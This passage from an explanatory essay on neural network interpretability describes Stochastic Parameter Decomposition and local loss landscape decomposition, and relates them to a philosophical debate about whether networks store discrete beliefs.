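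*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices, like the two terms of $M$. For each piece, a very small network predicts its importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1. It can therefore keep, shrink or remove pieces with an importance of 0 in any combination, and the main network's output should stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances down, so a piece should keep a high importance only if the main network's output depends on it.

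Applied to $M$, this method would favour the "dog" and "French" terms over the two columns of $M$, one for each input unit. Both pairs add up to $M$, but "dog" activates both units, so the network would need both columns to process it and only one of the two terms. If every input were a French dog with the two features in the same proportion, a single component could handle all of them, and the method would favour that instead. The number of components therefore depends on the data, as it did with sparse autoencoders.

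The method somewhat limits surplus components. An autoencoder can add a "French dog" latent to its dictionary without removing anything, but the pieces of a weight matrix must add up to that matrix, so any new piece must be subtracted from the others. Splitting a piece in two also raises the penalty, because the network then needs both halves. These constraints should make the results less arbitrary than a dictionary, but they don't prove that only one decomposition is possible.

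Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovers the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including Elhage and colleagues' network for compressing sparse features, a version of that network with an extra layer, and networks whose mechanisms span several layers. The older method struggled with two of the toy networks. Success is harder to interpret for another of the networks, which has 50 units and 100 features, because later studies disputed its interpretation.

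Each piece this method finds lies within a single layer, so a mechanism that spans two layers is split into at least two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues could group the pieces easily because they already knew the right answer. For a language model, they would need an algorithm to group them, and they also expect to need more stable training. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes another method, local loss landscape decomposition. It looks for directions in the space of weights by reconstructing gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the output. These directions don't have to add up to the weights, so they are better evidence about which changes matter for an input than about what the weights are made of.

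Many components can share the same weights, so they are not discrete in the sense of having separate locations, and their importance is a matter of degree. But on a given input, researchers can remove the unimportant components without changing the output. This gives a clear meaning to the question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense, because researchers can ask whether a component was active or idle when the network gave a particular answer.

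The Clouseau example would still be a problem for the method. Suppose his beliefs about the train and the hotel were two components, and either was enough for him to conclude that the butler was lying. Removing both would change his conclusion, so the method would have to count at least one as important. The penalty would favour counting only one, but nothing in the training objective would ensure that this was the belief he had actually used.

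A component also needn't correspond to a belief. The toy networks process features and don't store facts like "dogs have fur". Decomposing Network A would be a good test. If each proposition had its own component, those components would be the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument. But Network A correctly judged that cats have legs without being taught it, so its components may correspond to something more general, such as what dogs and cats have in common. Its weights would then contain discrete items, but "dogs have fur" wouldn't be one of them.
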